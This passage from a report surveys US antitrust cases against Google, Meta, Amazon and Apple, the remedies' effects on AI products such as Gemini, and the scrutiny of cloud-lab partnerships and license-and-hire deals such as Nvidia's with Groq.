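| Meta | FTC, December 2020 (Trump) | Meta not liable, November 2025 | None | The FTC is appealing |
| Google, advertising technology | Justice Department and 8 states, January 2023 (Biden) | Google liable, April 2025 | Behavioral, September 2026 | The department left an appeal open in September |
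| Amazon | FTC and 17 states, September 2023 (Biden) | None yet | None | Trial due on March 29, 2027 |
| Apple | Justice Department, 15 states and the District of Columbia, March 2024 (Biden) | None yet | None | Pretrial disputes, with settlement talks since July |

### How Google kept its search monopoly

Google paid billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarized the three kinds of contract he had found unlawful in August 2024. Under the first, browser developers such as Apple and Mozilla made Google their default search engine. The second required makers of Android phones to install Google's search products to get its other apps. Under the third, phone makers and wireless carriers received a share of Google's advertising revenue in return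 for exclusivity.

The harm built up over time, because a search engine improves by learning from its users' queries and clicks. Rivals such as Bing and DuckDuckGo were shut out of the main channels and could not collect enough of that data to match Google's quality. Other companies saw little point in investing in search. Google could also raise the price of its text ads without worrying about competitors.

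Google argued that the contracts gave people a better product, but Mehta disagreed. He held that Google had violated section 2 of the Sherman Act in two markets, general search and the text ads that appear beside search results. But he found that Google lacked monopoly power in the broader market for search advertising, and before trial he had thrown out the states' claim that Google's treatment of specialized sites such as Expedia had harmed competition in the markets they defined.

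### What each administration asked for

The Biden Justice Department filed its first detailed proposal in November 2024. The proposal would have required Google to sell the Chrome browser, and perhaps later the Android operating system, stop paying for search placement, and share data with rivals. Google would also have had to sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic.

In March 2025, a few days before the Senate confirmed Gail Slater, Trump's Justice Department filed a revised proposal. It kept the sale of Chrome, the conditional sale of Android and nearly all of the limits on payments. In the clearest softening between the two administrations, it dropped the demand that Google give up its AI stakes, which Anthropic had opposed, and asked only for advance notice of future investments. The department said that a ban could have unintended consequences in a field that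 was still changing.

Google offered much less than that. It proposed a three-year ban on exclusive contracts and said it had already removed the offending terms from its agreements. Its proposal covered two AI products, the Gemini app and Google Assistant, so the two sides agreed before the hearing that the order should cover AI in some form, but they disagreed about how far it should go.

### How AI entered the remedy

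In the Google search case, Judge Mehta wrote that AI had "changed the course of this case". When he heard the evidence on liability in late 2023, no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. At the remedies hearing in April and May 2025, the government's first witness put generative AI at the center of the case.

He first found that chatbots partly compete with search engines. Witnesses from Google and OpenAI testified that the two overlap. People ask both for information, but chatbots also write code and make images, and search engines still handle most shopping queries and requests to find a particular website. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it began putting AI summaries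 above its results. AI might therefore threaten Google's monopoly, but Google could also use it to strengthen that monopoly.

Mehta then considered how a search monopoly might carry over into AI. A language model learns from data collected before a certain date and sometimes makes things up. To answer a question about today's news, a chatbot can use grounding, which means turning the user's prompt into a search query, sending it to a search engine and writing an answer from the results. Poor search results lead to poorer answers, so a company that controls the best search engine controls something its AI rivals need. OpenAI had asked Google for a grounding partnership, but Google declined. OpenAI started building its own search index because of quality problems with other suppliers.

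From January 2025, Google also paid Samsung to install the Gemini app on its phones and make Gemini the assistant that answers when the user holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". Samsung remained free to work with other AI companies, so this wasn't the kind of contract Mehta had condemned in search, but Google was again paying a phone maker to make its product the default.

Finally, Mehta considered whether Google already dominated AI and found that it did not. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024 and Gemini had 7%. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI more than 200 million and Gemini 140 million. Among the six chatbots Google gave figures for, ChatGPT had about 71% of queries and Gemini 8%. Mehta called the field "highly competitive", relying heavily on testimony from Google's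 executives, who had an obvious reason to describe it that way. But OpenAI's witness agreed with them, even though OpenAI stood to gain from tougher limits on Google.

The court extended the order to Gemini partly because Google could use search to get ahead in AI, but it also left more to the market, in part because Google already faced competition from AI.

### Why Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome

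The government argued that Google should have to sell Chrome because it would otherwise keep a major route to search that it didn't have to pay anyone for. Mehta's 2024 findings supported this argument. He had found that about a fifth of US searches came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, and that this added to the effect of the default contracts.

Google broke the law through its contracts with other companies, and owning a browser was not part of the violation. Judge Mehta wrote that the plaintiffs "overreached" in seeking to make Google sell assets that it "did not use to effect any illegal restraints". A brief by former antitrust enforcers proposed that the government should have to show a significant causal connection between the asset and the way the company kept its monopoly, and that a sale is reasonable and necessary to repair the harm, according to Hughes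 Hubbard, a law firm whose counsel had joined the brief. Mehta found that the government had shown neither, and called the sale of Chrome "a poor fit for this case".

He refused to ban payments for default placement for a different reason. Mozilla, Apple, Samsung and others depend on that money to varying degrees, and he thought cutting it off would do substantial and "in some cases, crippling" damage to them and to consumers. He also thought that AI had changed who could bid against Google. A well-funded AI lab might outbid Google for a place on the iPhone, which a small search engine could never do. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes his observation that startups and established companies now have hundreds of billions of dollars for AI products that threaten traditional search.

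Mehta also rejected most of the government's AI-specific requests. He did not require Google to give notice of AI investments, or to let websites keep their content out of its AI models while staying in its search results. He also did not forbid Google from favoring its own products. He thought these demands had too little to do with the violation.

### What the order means for Gemini

The order lasts six years and treats Gemini almost exactly like the search engine. Google may not:

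- license the Play Store or any other app on condition that a phone maker installs or promotes Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini;
- pay for the placement of one of these products on condition that the partner also places another;
- pay on condition that a partner keeps one of them in place for more than a year;
- stop a partner from also distributing a rival search engine, browser or AI product.

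The order still lets Google pay Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant. But Google may not withhold the Play Store or search payments if Samsung prefers ChatGPT, and it has to let Samsung reconsider every year. This changed little in the companies' original agreement, which ran for three years but already let either company leave annually and allowed Samsung to work with other AI services. The order's main effect is to stop Google from writing stricter contracts later, when Gemini might be harder to refuse.

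That has some value because restrictive terms had begun to appear. Under a 2024 marketing agreement, Motorola could not spend Google's money on promoting any other company's AI assistant. Motorola later agreed to install the AI search app Perplexity on new phones, but not on the home screen, and users could not open it by voice. Rivals can get onto phones, but not always in the best positions, and the order does not entitle them to better ones.

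Google also keeps the advantages of owning Android. For example, AICore, the Android software that helps AI models run on the phone itself, supports only Google's own model. Another company could arrange its own access to the phone's chips, but a phone maker might not want to install a second system. Because Mehta refused to ban self-preferencing, the order does not address this.

### Who may receive Google's search data

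Google must share part of its search index (its catalog of the web) and some data on how people interact with results, but not its advertising data. It must also sell search results and search ads to rivals while they build their own technology, mostly on ordinary commercial terms. These requirements are meant to take away some of the benefit Google got from years of exclusive contracts.

Only a "Qualified Competitor" can use these rights. To qualify, a company has to meet data-security standards, pose no risk to national security, and persuade the government that it plans to compete with Google in search or search advertising. A technical committee advises on which companies qualify. Bing and DuckDuckGo are obvious candidates. OpenAI has a good case because it is building a search index and its witness called search a necessary part of the "super assistant" it wants ChatGPT to become. A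 lab that sells only coding tools probably would not qualify, and a Chinese lab such as DeepSeek would probably fail on security grounds.

This may turn out to be the most valuable part of the order for AI companies, because it deals with grounding, where Google's search monopoly most directly affects the quality of a rival's product. Its value depends on details that the two sides are still disputing. In October 2026, more than a year after the ruling, Google told Mehta's court that federal and state enforcers were demanding measures that went beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

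### The search appeals

Google wants the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to overturn the finding that it broke the law. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," its lawyers wrote in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They argue that Apple and others chose Google because it was the best search engine, and that paying for a good position is ordinary business. If the appeals court agrees, the whole order will be thrown out, including the limits on Gemini contracts.

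The government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding and toughen the remedy. In its July 2026 brief, it criticized Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument in October that without a ban on payments for default status, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

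The states have identified the weakest point in the order. Mehta accepted that a remedy should deny Google the fruits of its violation, and monopoly revenue is one of those fruits. He declined to ban Google's payments for a practical reason, which was that a ban would hurt the companies that receive them, some of which make competing browsers. Whether that reason is enough depends largely on how much discretion a trial judge has, and appeals courts usually allow a good deal. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

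### Google's advertising technology

When someone opens a news page, the publisher's ad server offers the ad space for sale and an exchange auctions it to advertisers. Google owned both the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that Google had unlawfully monopolized both markets and tied the two products together.

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, describes some of Google's rules. "First Look" gave Google's ad exchange, AdX, the first chance to buy a publisher's ad space, and "Last Look" let it see the best competing bid before making its own. Under "Unified Pricing Rules", a publisher could not set a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Publishers paid too much to reach advertisers and lost control over their own prices.

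The Biden administration had asked for a break-up when it filed the case. Trump's Justice Department won the ruling on liability and then asked Brinkema to make Google sell both AdX and DFP. She refused on September 2, 2026, writing that divestiture was "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). Her order instead limits Google's ability to favor itself and the ads that run through its own servers, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. She also declined to make Google publish the code behind DFP's auctions, Rijo (2026) reported in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*.

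Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported later that month that the department had praised the order while leaving itself room to appeal the refusal of a break-up. The case affects AI mainly through publishers, who earn money from ads on pages that chatbots increasingly summarize. Publishers did poorly in both Google cases, as Brinkema left Google in control of the auctions and Mehta gave publishers no new say over how Google's AI uses their work. Montoya concludes that the two rulings together change very little.

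### Meta and the market that moved

The FTC sued Meta (then called Facebook) in December 2020, under a Republican chairman. It claimed that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 because it feared them as competitors. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint because it included too little about Facebook's market share. The FTC filed a stronger version under Lina Khan in August 2021 and took it to trial under Andrew Ferguson in April 2025. On November 18, 2025, Boasberg ruled for Meta.

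The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking services", meaning apps that people use mainly to keep up with friends and family. Under that definition, Meta had few competitors besides Snapchat. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube for users' time.

A hypothetical example shows why this mattered so much. Suppose people spend 80 hours on Meta's apps for every 20 on Snapchat. If those are the only apps in the market, Meta has an 80% share and looks like a monopolist. If the market also includes TikTok, where people spend another 60 hours, Meta's share falls to 50%, below the level at which courts usually infer monopoly power. Adding 80 hours of YouTube reduces it to a third.

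Boasberg included both TikTok and YouTube in the market, and said that including TikTok alone would have been enough to defeat the FTC's case. He based this on how people used the apps. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at friends' posts, and the rest went largely to videos and other material the apps recommended. When TikTok or one of Meta's apps became unavailable, many users moved to the other company's product.

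The date of the alleged monopoly mattered as much as the market definition. The FTC Act lets the commission go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and Boasberg read this to mean that the FTC had to prove a monopoly at the time of trial. Proof that Meta had one in 2014, or even in 2020, wasn't enough. A drawback of this rule is that a company can buy its rivals, profit for a decade and win in court because the market has since changed. But the FTC wanted to break up Meta in 2025, and it is hard to see how that would restore competition if Meta no longer had a monopoly.

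In October 2026 the FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to reinstate the case on appeal and continued to defend its narrow market definition, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The best argument for that definition is that TikTok doesn't help people keep up with friends and family, however many hours they spend on it. Meta replies that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, as MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reported. Those figures reflect what Meta chooses to display as well as what users want. The US Chamber of Commerce and other groups have backed Meta on competition in social media and on the FTC's legal authority to sue, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

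The outcome could still affect AI, because Meta distributes its assistant mostly through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. If the FTC won the appeal and forced Meta to sell two of those apps, Meta AI would lose much of its distribution. Any sale would be at least several years away.

### Amazon and Apple

Khan's FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in Seattle in September 2023. Their main claim is that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, by pushing their products down in its search results or removing the button that lets customers buy immediately. Suppose a seller can charge $18 on its own website, where it pays no Amazon fees, but has to charge $20 on Amazon to cover the fees. If the lower price would lose it most of its Amazon sales, it may charge $20 everywhere. Amazon's fees would then raise prices even for people who never shop on Amazon.

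Trump's FTC has continued the case against Amazon. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported that in October 2026 the two sides disagreed over whether the trial should start in late March 2027 or be delayed because of a related California case. Amazon also asked the judge to dismiss part of the suit that month, according to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reported further pretrial filings on November 30 and a trial date of March 29, before a judge without a jury. Sellers say that Amazon's fees and policies have worsened since the FTC sued, according to *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026).

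The FTC's case against Amazon covers its store but not the cloud business that rents computing to AI labs, so Amazon's position in AI would change little even if the FTC won completely.

The Apple case could matter more for AI. Jonathan Kanter's Antitrust Division sued in New Jersey in March 2024, claiming that Apple protects its smartphone monopoly by limiting what rival apps and devices can do on an iPhone. *Apple and DOJ in Early Settlement Talks Over iPhone Antitrust Case* (Park, 2026) gives the example of an Apple Watch that may stop working when its owner switches to an Android phone. The complaint isn't mainly about AI, but an assistant that can read messages, open apps and make payments needs the kind of access that the government accuses Apple of withholding. In June 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

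A year later the department was discussing a settlement. *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Apple had made several offers and that the administration's antitrust chief wanted to resolve inherited cases quickly. In October, AppleInsider's *Vocal developers dismayed at DOJ considering antitrust settlement with Apple* (2026) reported that Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and has fought Apple in court for years, said it feared a deal that would do nothing to deter Apple. The same month, the two sides were deadlocked over whether Apple must hand over newer documents, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026). The department's leaders, who now run the division directly, will decide whether to settle, and a judge would then review the terms under the Tunney Act.

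### Have the two administrations followed the same policy?

The evidence that enforcement continued across administrations is fairly strong. Each administration inherited cases from the other party and argued them in court, and none dropped a case outright. Continuing a suit that is nearly ready for trial shows little conviction, so the decisions where officials had a real choice are better evidence. Trump's Justice Department asked for the sale of Chrome, and later of AdX. It was still seeking a tougher search remedy in July 2026, five months after Slater left. The FTC has continued its appeal against Meta even though Mark Zuckerberg joined the president's science council in March.

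There are also signs of softening. The department gave up on making Google sell its AI stakes, and it is negotiating with Apple. All five monopoly cases predate Trump's return to office. The most notable new suit against any of the four companies concerns deception, not monopoly. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reported that the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon in August 2026 of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion. The administration has so far continued its predecessors' monopoly policy without adding to it, and a weak settlement with Apple would be the first clear break.

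### Did the remedies come too late for AI?

Critics of the Google rulings say the government won but gained little. Sandeep Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that two judges found Google had broken the law and then refused to take away its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

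Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, who headed the Antitrust Division under Obama, call for forward-looking policy on AI competition in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (Wheeler and Baer, 2025), a Brookings discussion of Mehta's ruling. The timing of the cases supports their view, since ChatGPT appeared and gained hundreds of millions of users while the search and Meta cases were in court. A court that acts only after a long trial about past conduct will usually be late in a market that changes this quickly.

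ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposes breaking up Big Tech, welcomed Mehta's ruling for the same reason that Vaheesan disliked it. It predicted that his strict standard would make other break-ups unlikely, including those of Google's advertising business and Meta, even if the government won. Brinkema's decision a year later confirmed this prediction for Google's advertising business. Meta won its case, so the question of a break-up did not arise.

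The best defense of the judges is that they could punish only what the government had proved. Mehta had found that Google used unlawful contracts to protect its search engine, but not that it had done anything illegal in AI, where it was well behind OpenAI. He wrote that judges should approach remedies with humility, since he had to "gaze into a crystal ball". Ordering a break-up to prevent Google from dominating AI would have meant relying on a forecast about a market that no one had predicted correctly two years earlier. A mistaken break-up would also be very hard to reverse, whereas he can tighten a behavioral order later. He said he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if the other measures don't restore competition.

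The criticism that the remedy came too late applies less to AI than to search. The order came more than a decade after Google began using the contracts for search, but Gemini still had less than a tenth of its market, which is early for an antitrust order. The case also had some effect before the order. Google's April 2025 agreement with Samsung, signed days before the remedies hearing, expressly allowed Samsung to work with other search engines and AI services.

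The criticism that the remedies are too weak is harder to answer. The order prevents Google from repeating in AI what it did in search, but Google can still pay for Gemini to be the default, build it into Android and Chrome, and use its search index to improve it. Whether the order will be enough depends on whether rivals can afford to bid for good positions on phones and whether the shared search data helps them. Mehta's promise to reconsider offers less protection than it seems to, because someone would have to show him that competition had not recovered, and by then a company could have built the kind of lead in AI that Google once had in search.

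## AI investments, hiring deals and Nvidia's purchases

Large technology companies have sometimes bought startups for their technology. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $500 million or more, and that team now builds Gemini. Amazon paid a reported $370 million in 2015 for Annapurna Labs, which designs its AI chips. With newer AI companies, Big Tech has more often taken non-voting stakes, or licensed the technology and hired the founders. These deals can give the larger company much of what a purchase would, usually without a merger filing. The FTC and the Justice Department have looked into several of them but had not gone to court over any by early December 2026.

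### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about three partnerships in which a cloud company had invested in an AI lab. It relied on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for an industry study. The act also lets it publish what it learns, except trade secrets and confidential business information.

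FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) in January 2025, three days before Trump took office. They blacked out many passages and often attributed a practice to "at least one" partnership without naming it, so readers can't tell how common some of the terms were. The sums below had already appeared in the press or in company announcements.

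| Partnership | Invested in the lab | Lab's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in it, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on the company's computing, and supplying that computing costs $2.5 billion. The cloud company has then acquired $4 billion worth of shares for $2.5 billion, which an ordinary investor couldn't do. It also risks less than the full $4 billion. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing or use it itself.

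The investors had far fewer formal rights than an owner would. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and the premerger filing rules cover only voting shares. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Another term effectively stopped a lab from offering a newer or better model through its own service than through its partner's cloud. Customers lose out because the lab might otherwise have competed for them by releasing its best model on its own service first.

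Access to information may have mattered more than any of these rights. Some cloud companies could study their partners' models and training methods, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One saw weekly figures for its partner's revenue. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until it had its own competitive model. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a participant called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. All three cloud companies were developing models that might compete with their partners'.

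The labs got computing at a discount, technical support and a sales channel. Computing was so scarce at the time that one cloud company admitted internally it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. The staff worried that a cloud company with a stake in one lab might give that lab's rivals less computing or worse terms.

They also worried that labs would find it hard to leave. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. In a statement the FTC published, Lina Khan summarized the risks as lock-in, startups deprived of key inputs, and exposure of sensitive information.

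Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but dissented from its discussion of these risks. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called that discussion speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry, and advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He was right about the limits of the evidence, and the staff had said that they had not analyzed the effect on competition. But in the section he rejected, the staff explained how Big Tech could come to control AI innovators, the danger he warned of in the same statement.

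### After the study

The FTC brought no case over the three partnerships. Seven months into Trump's term, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain. Britain's competition authority opened merger inquiries in 2024 into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, and later closed both. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reported that the FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, but over possible harm to consumers.

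Meanwhile, the labs loosened some of these ties without a lawsuit. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025, keeping only a right to match other offers, which it gave up in October. In November 2025 Anthropic, which already had Amazon and Google as investors, added Microsoft and Nvidia and promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

This weakens the concern about lock-in, since a lab with a strong enough model can evidently get several cloud companies to bid for its business. But the same events also made the pattern the staff described more common, because more suppliers now own parts of the labs that buy from them. OpenAI and Anthropic also had more bargaining power than almost any other startup, so their success is weak evidence of what a small lab could negotiate.

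### How a license-and-hire deal works

A license-and-hire deal moves a startup's team to the larger company, while an investment leaves the team in place. Lawyers also call such a deal a "reverse acquihire", and Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) describes it as an increasingly common way for large technology firms to get scarce AI talent.

Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, was the first prominent example. Microsoft paid for a license to Inflection's models and offered jobs to most of its staff and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who became head of Microsoft's consumer AI division. According to the American Action Forum, a policy group, the license cost $620 million, and Microsoft paid another $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay its investors. It kept its name and technology,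 found new managers and turned to selling AI to businesses.

Microsoft took a nonexclusive license from Inflection and hired its team. The filing rules don't treat a nonexclusive license as an asset or hiring as an acquisition. If Microsoft had bought Inflection for $650 million, it would almost certainly have had to notify the government and wait. Inflection's investors got their money back much as they would have in a sale.

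Under a rule against evasion, the agencies may disregard a deal's structure and look at its substance if the companies chose that structure to avoid a filing. But the agencies would have to prove that purpose, and the companies can usually offer another reason, such as not wanting to take on the startup's debts or legal problems. The agencies would also have to show that the deal was in substance an acquisition, even though employees are not property and the ones who moved could have quit anyway.

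Britain's competition authority, by contrast, decided in 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger under British law, because the team and its know-how had moved together. It then cleared the deal because it found that Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

| Startup | Large firm, date | Reported sum | Who moved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Chief executive and most staff | Britain cleared the deal; Inflection changed its business |
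| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | Not disclosed | Founders and about two-thirds of staff | No US case |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Chief executive and others | Still operating; no US case |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14–15 billion | Chief executive and others | Meta holds 49% without a vote; some customers left |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive and some researchers | Cognition bought the rest of the company |
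| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | $17–20 billion | Chief executive, chief operating officer and others | Still operating; under Justice Department investigation |

The deals affect competition differently. Google's deal with Character.AI brought back the startup's chief executive, Noam Shazeer, who had left Google in frustration, to help lead work on Gemini. Scale AI supplied training data to several labs. After Meta bought nearly half of the company, some of those labs no longer wanted to show Scale their plans, and Meta's rivals had to find another supplier.

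OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, for about $3 billion. After that deal collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and a few days later Cognition, a smaller competitor, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf's product survived and is owned by a startup, which is better for competition than an outright sale to Google would have been.

In 2021 the FTC published a study of 616 purchases that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made over about a decade without reporting them to the antitrust agencies. Of these, 94 were large enough that a report may have been required, but an exemption or another rule excused them. More than three-quarters of the 616 included clauses that stopped founders or key employees from competing with the buyer.

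### The FTC's warnings in 2026

In January 2026, a year after his dissent, Ferguson told Bloomberg Television that the FTC was "beginning to examine" hiring deals, or "acqui-hires", to make sure that companies weren't using them to get around merger review, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). He said that the FTC couldn't write one rule to fit every deal but might issue guidance "in the coming months", according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026).

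A day earlier, his colleague Mark Meador had said that the FTC could examine such deals even when nobody filed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Meador also worried that a large firm might recruit people mainly to keep them away from rivals, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

Ferguson is concerned about whether companies broke the filing rules, and Meador about whether their deals did harm. The agencies could prove either without the other, since a company might have broken the rules in a deal that hurt nobody. If a company followed the rules but removed its most promising competitor, the government would have to bring an ordinary merger or monopoly case.

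In February, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked both agencies to investigate recent deals by Nvidia, Meta and Google, writing that the agencies "should not allow these companies to avoid the typical reviews" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

By early December the FTC had neither issued guidance nor brought a case. The law firm WilmerHale was advising companies to consider writing down their reasons for not filing, which would help them if the government later accused them of evasion.

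### The Groq investigation

The Justice Department has gone further with Nvidia's deal with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running trained AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia took a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology and hired several of the startup's executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. The department opened an investigation soon afterwards and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Reuters valued the deal at $17 billion, while other outlets have put it at $20 billion.

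The department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid merger review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that this would be hard to prove because the usual antitrust test is whether control of a company has changed hands, and a nonexclusive license doesn't transfer control. Groq still exists, still sells cloud services and may license its designs to others, but it may be a much weaker competitor without the people who created those designs.

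If investigators find a violation, they could seek a fine but probably would not try to undo the deal. Fines for failing to file run to a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year would cost Nvidia about $19 million, roughly 0.1% of what it paid. That is unlikely to change how a company of Nvidia's size designs its deals. The threat of a court order to unwind the deal could change that, although nobody can make Ross return to Groq.

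The investigation does not seem to have deterred Nvidia. In August 2026, eight months after the investigation began, Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license the models of Poolside, a startup that builds AI for programmers, according to 华尔街见闻's *规避反垄断审查？英伟达被美司法部调查* (2026). It also planned to invest $1 billion in Poolside and hire more than 100 of its employees.

The case is politically awkward because Groq's investors include 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. A finding against the deal would cast doubt on a transaction from which his firm presumably profited. No evidence has emerged that this affected the investigation, which was still open in September.

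### The case for these deals

Nvidia responds that the Groq deal shows the American system working "to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers". A serious argument for this view is that investors expect most of the AI startups they back to fail, so they need large payments from the few that succeed. If the government blocked every sale to a big company, investors would expect lower returns and fund fewer startups. Strict merger review probably encouraged license-and-hire deals, because they gave founders a quick exit when a sale might have taken a year and then failed.

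The argument is stronger for investments than for hiring deals, which pay the people who built a competitor to stop running it. Investments can add a competitor or keep one in business. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have trained models that compete with Google's without billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

A hiring deal also doesn't reward everyone in the company. Founders and the chosen engineers get new jobs, often with very large pay packages. Employees who stay behind may hold shares in a company that has lost its leaders, and what they receive depends on terms the founders negotiated.

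A high price doesn't settle the matter either, because a dominant firm may outbid everyone else for a potential rival's technology to protect its own profits, as the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982. Suppose a chip company would earn $100 billion a year without a certain rival and $90 billion with it, while the rival would earn $3 billion. An outside buyer would gain $3 billion a year by buying the rival, but the chip company would gain $10 billion, even if it never used the technology.

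Before the deal, investors had valued Groq at about $7 billion, so Nvidia paid at least 2.4 times as much. That price fits the Gilbert and Newbery account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Nvidia could sell Groq's designs to far more customers than Groq could. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that a processor based on those designs, the Groq 3 LPX, was in full production, so it evidently did not license the technology to keep it off the market. Customers may well benefit from the new chip, but Ross's team no longer competes with Nvidia for their business.

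### Microsoft and Arm

The FTC's largest known investigation of an AI supplier concerns Microsoft. It began in late 2024, in the last months of Khan's term, and covers cloud computing, software licensing and AI. Ferguson continued it, and in February 2026 the agency was reportedly demanding information from Microsoft's competitors. The FTC has not announced a result.

Much of the complaint is about the price of running Microsoft's older software. A business that depends on Windows Server can often run it more cheaply on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, than on Amazon's or Google's. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey in which US technology managers said they stayed with Azure largely to avoid the higher cost of running their software elsewhere, and called for regulators to step in. This matters for AI because a business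 tends to run AI where it already keeps its data. If Microsoft uses licensing to bring that data to Azure, it may gain AI customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival. But a survey of customers can't show whether the price difference excludes rivals or is just a discount for buying two things from one company.

In 2021, the FTC sued over Nvidia's bid for Arm, concerned that Nvidia would have a reason to hold back the companies that license Arm's designs. The FTC's reported inquiry into Arm raises a similar concern, because Arm stayed independent but now makes its own chips. Qualcomm, which licenses Arm's designs and competes with it, reportedly complained to regulators about Arm in 2025.

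Merger law doesn't apply here because Arm hasn't bought another company. The FTC would need to show unlawful monopolization or an unfair method of competition, and courts have made it hard to win a case that depends on a company's refusal to deal with its rivals. The FTC has not publicly accused Arm of breaking the law.

### Nvidia before Hugging Face

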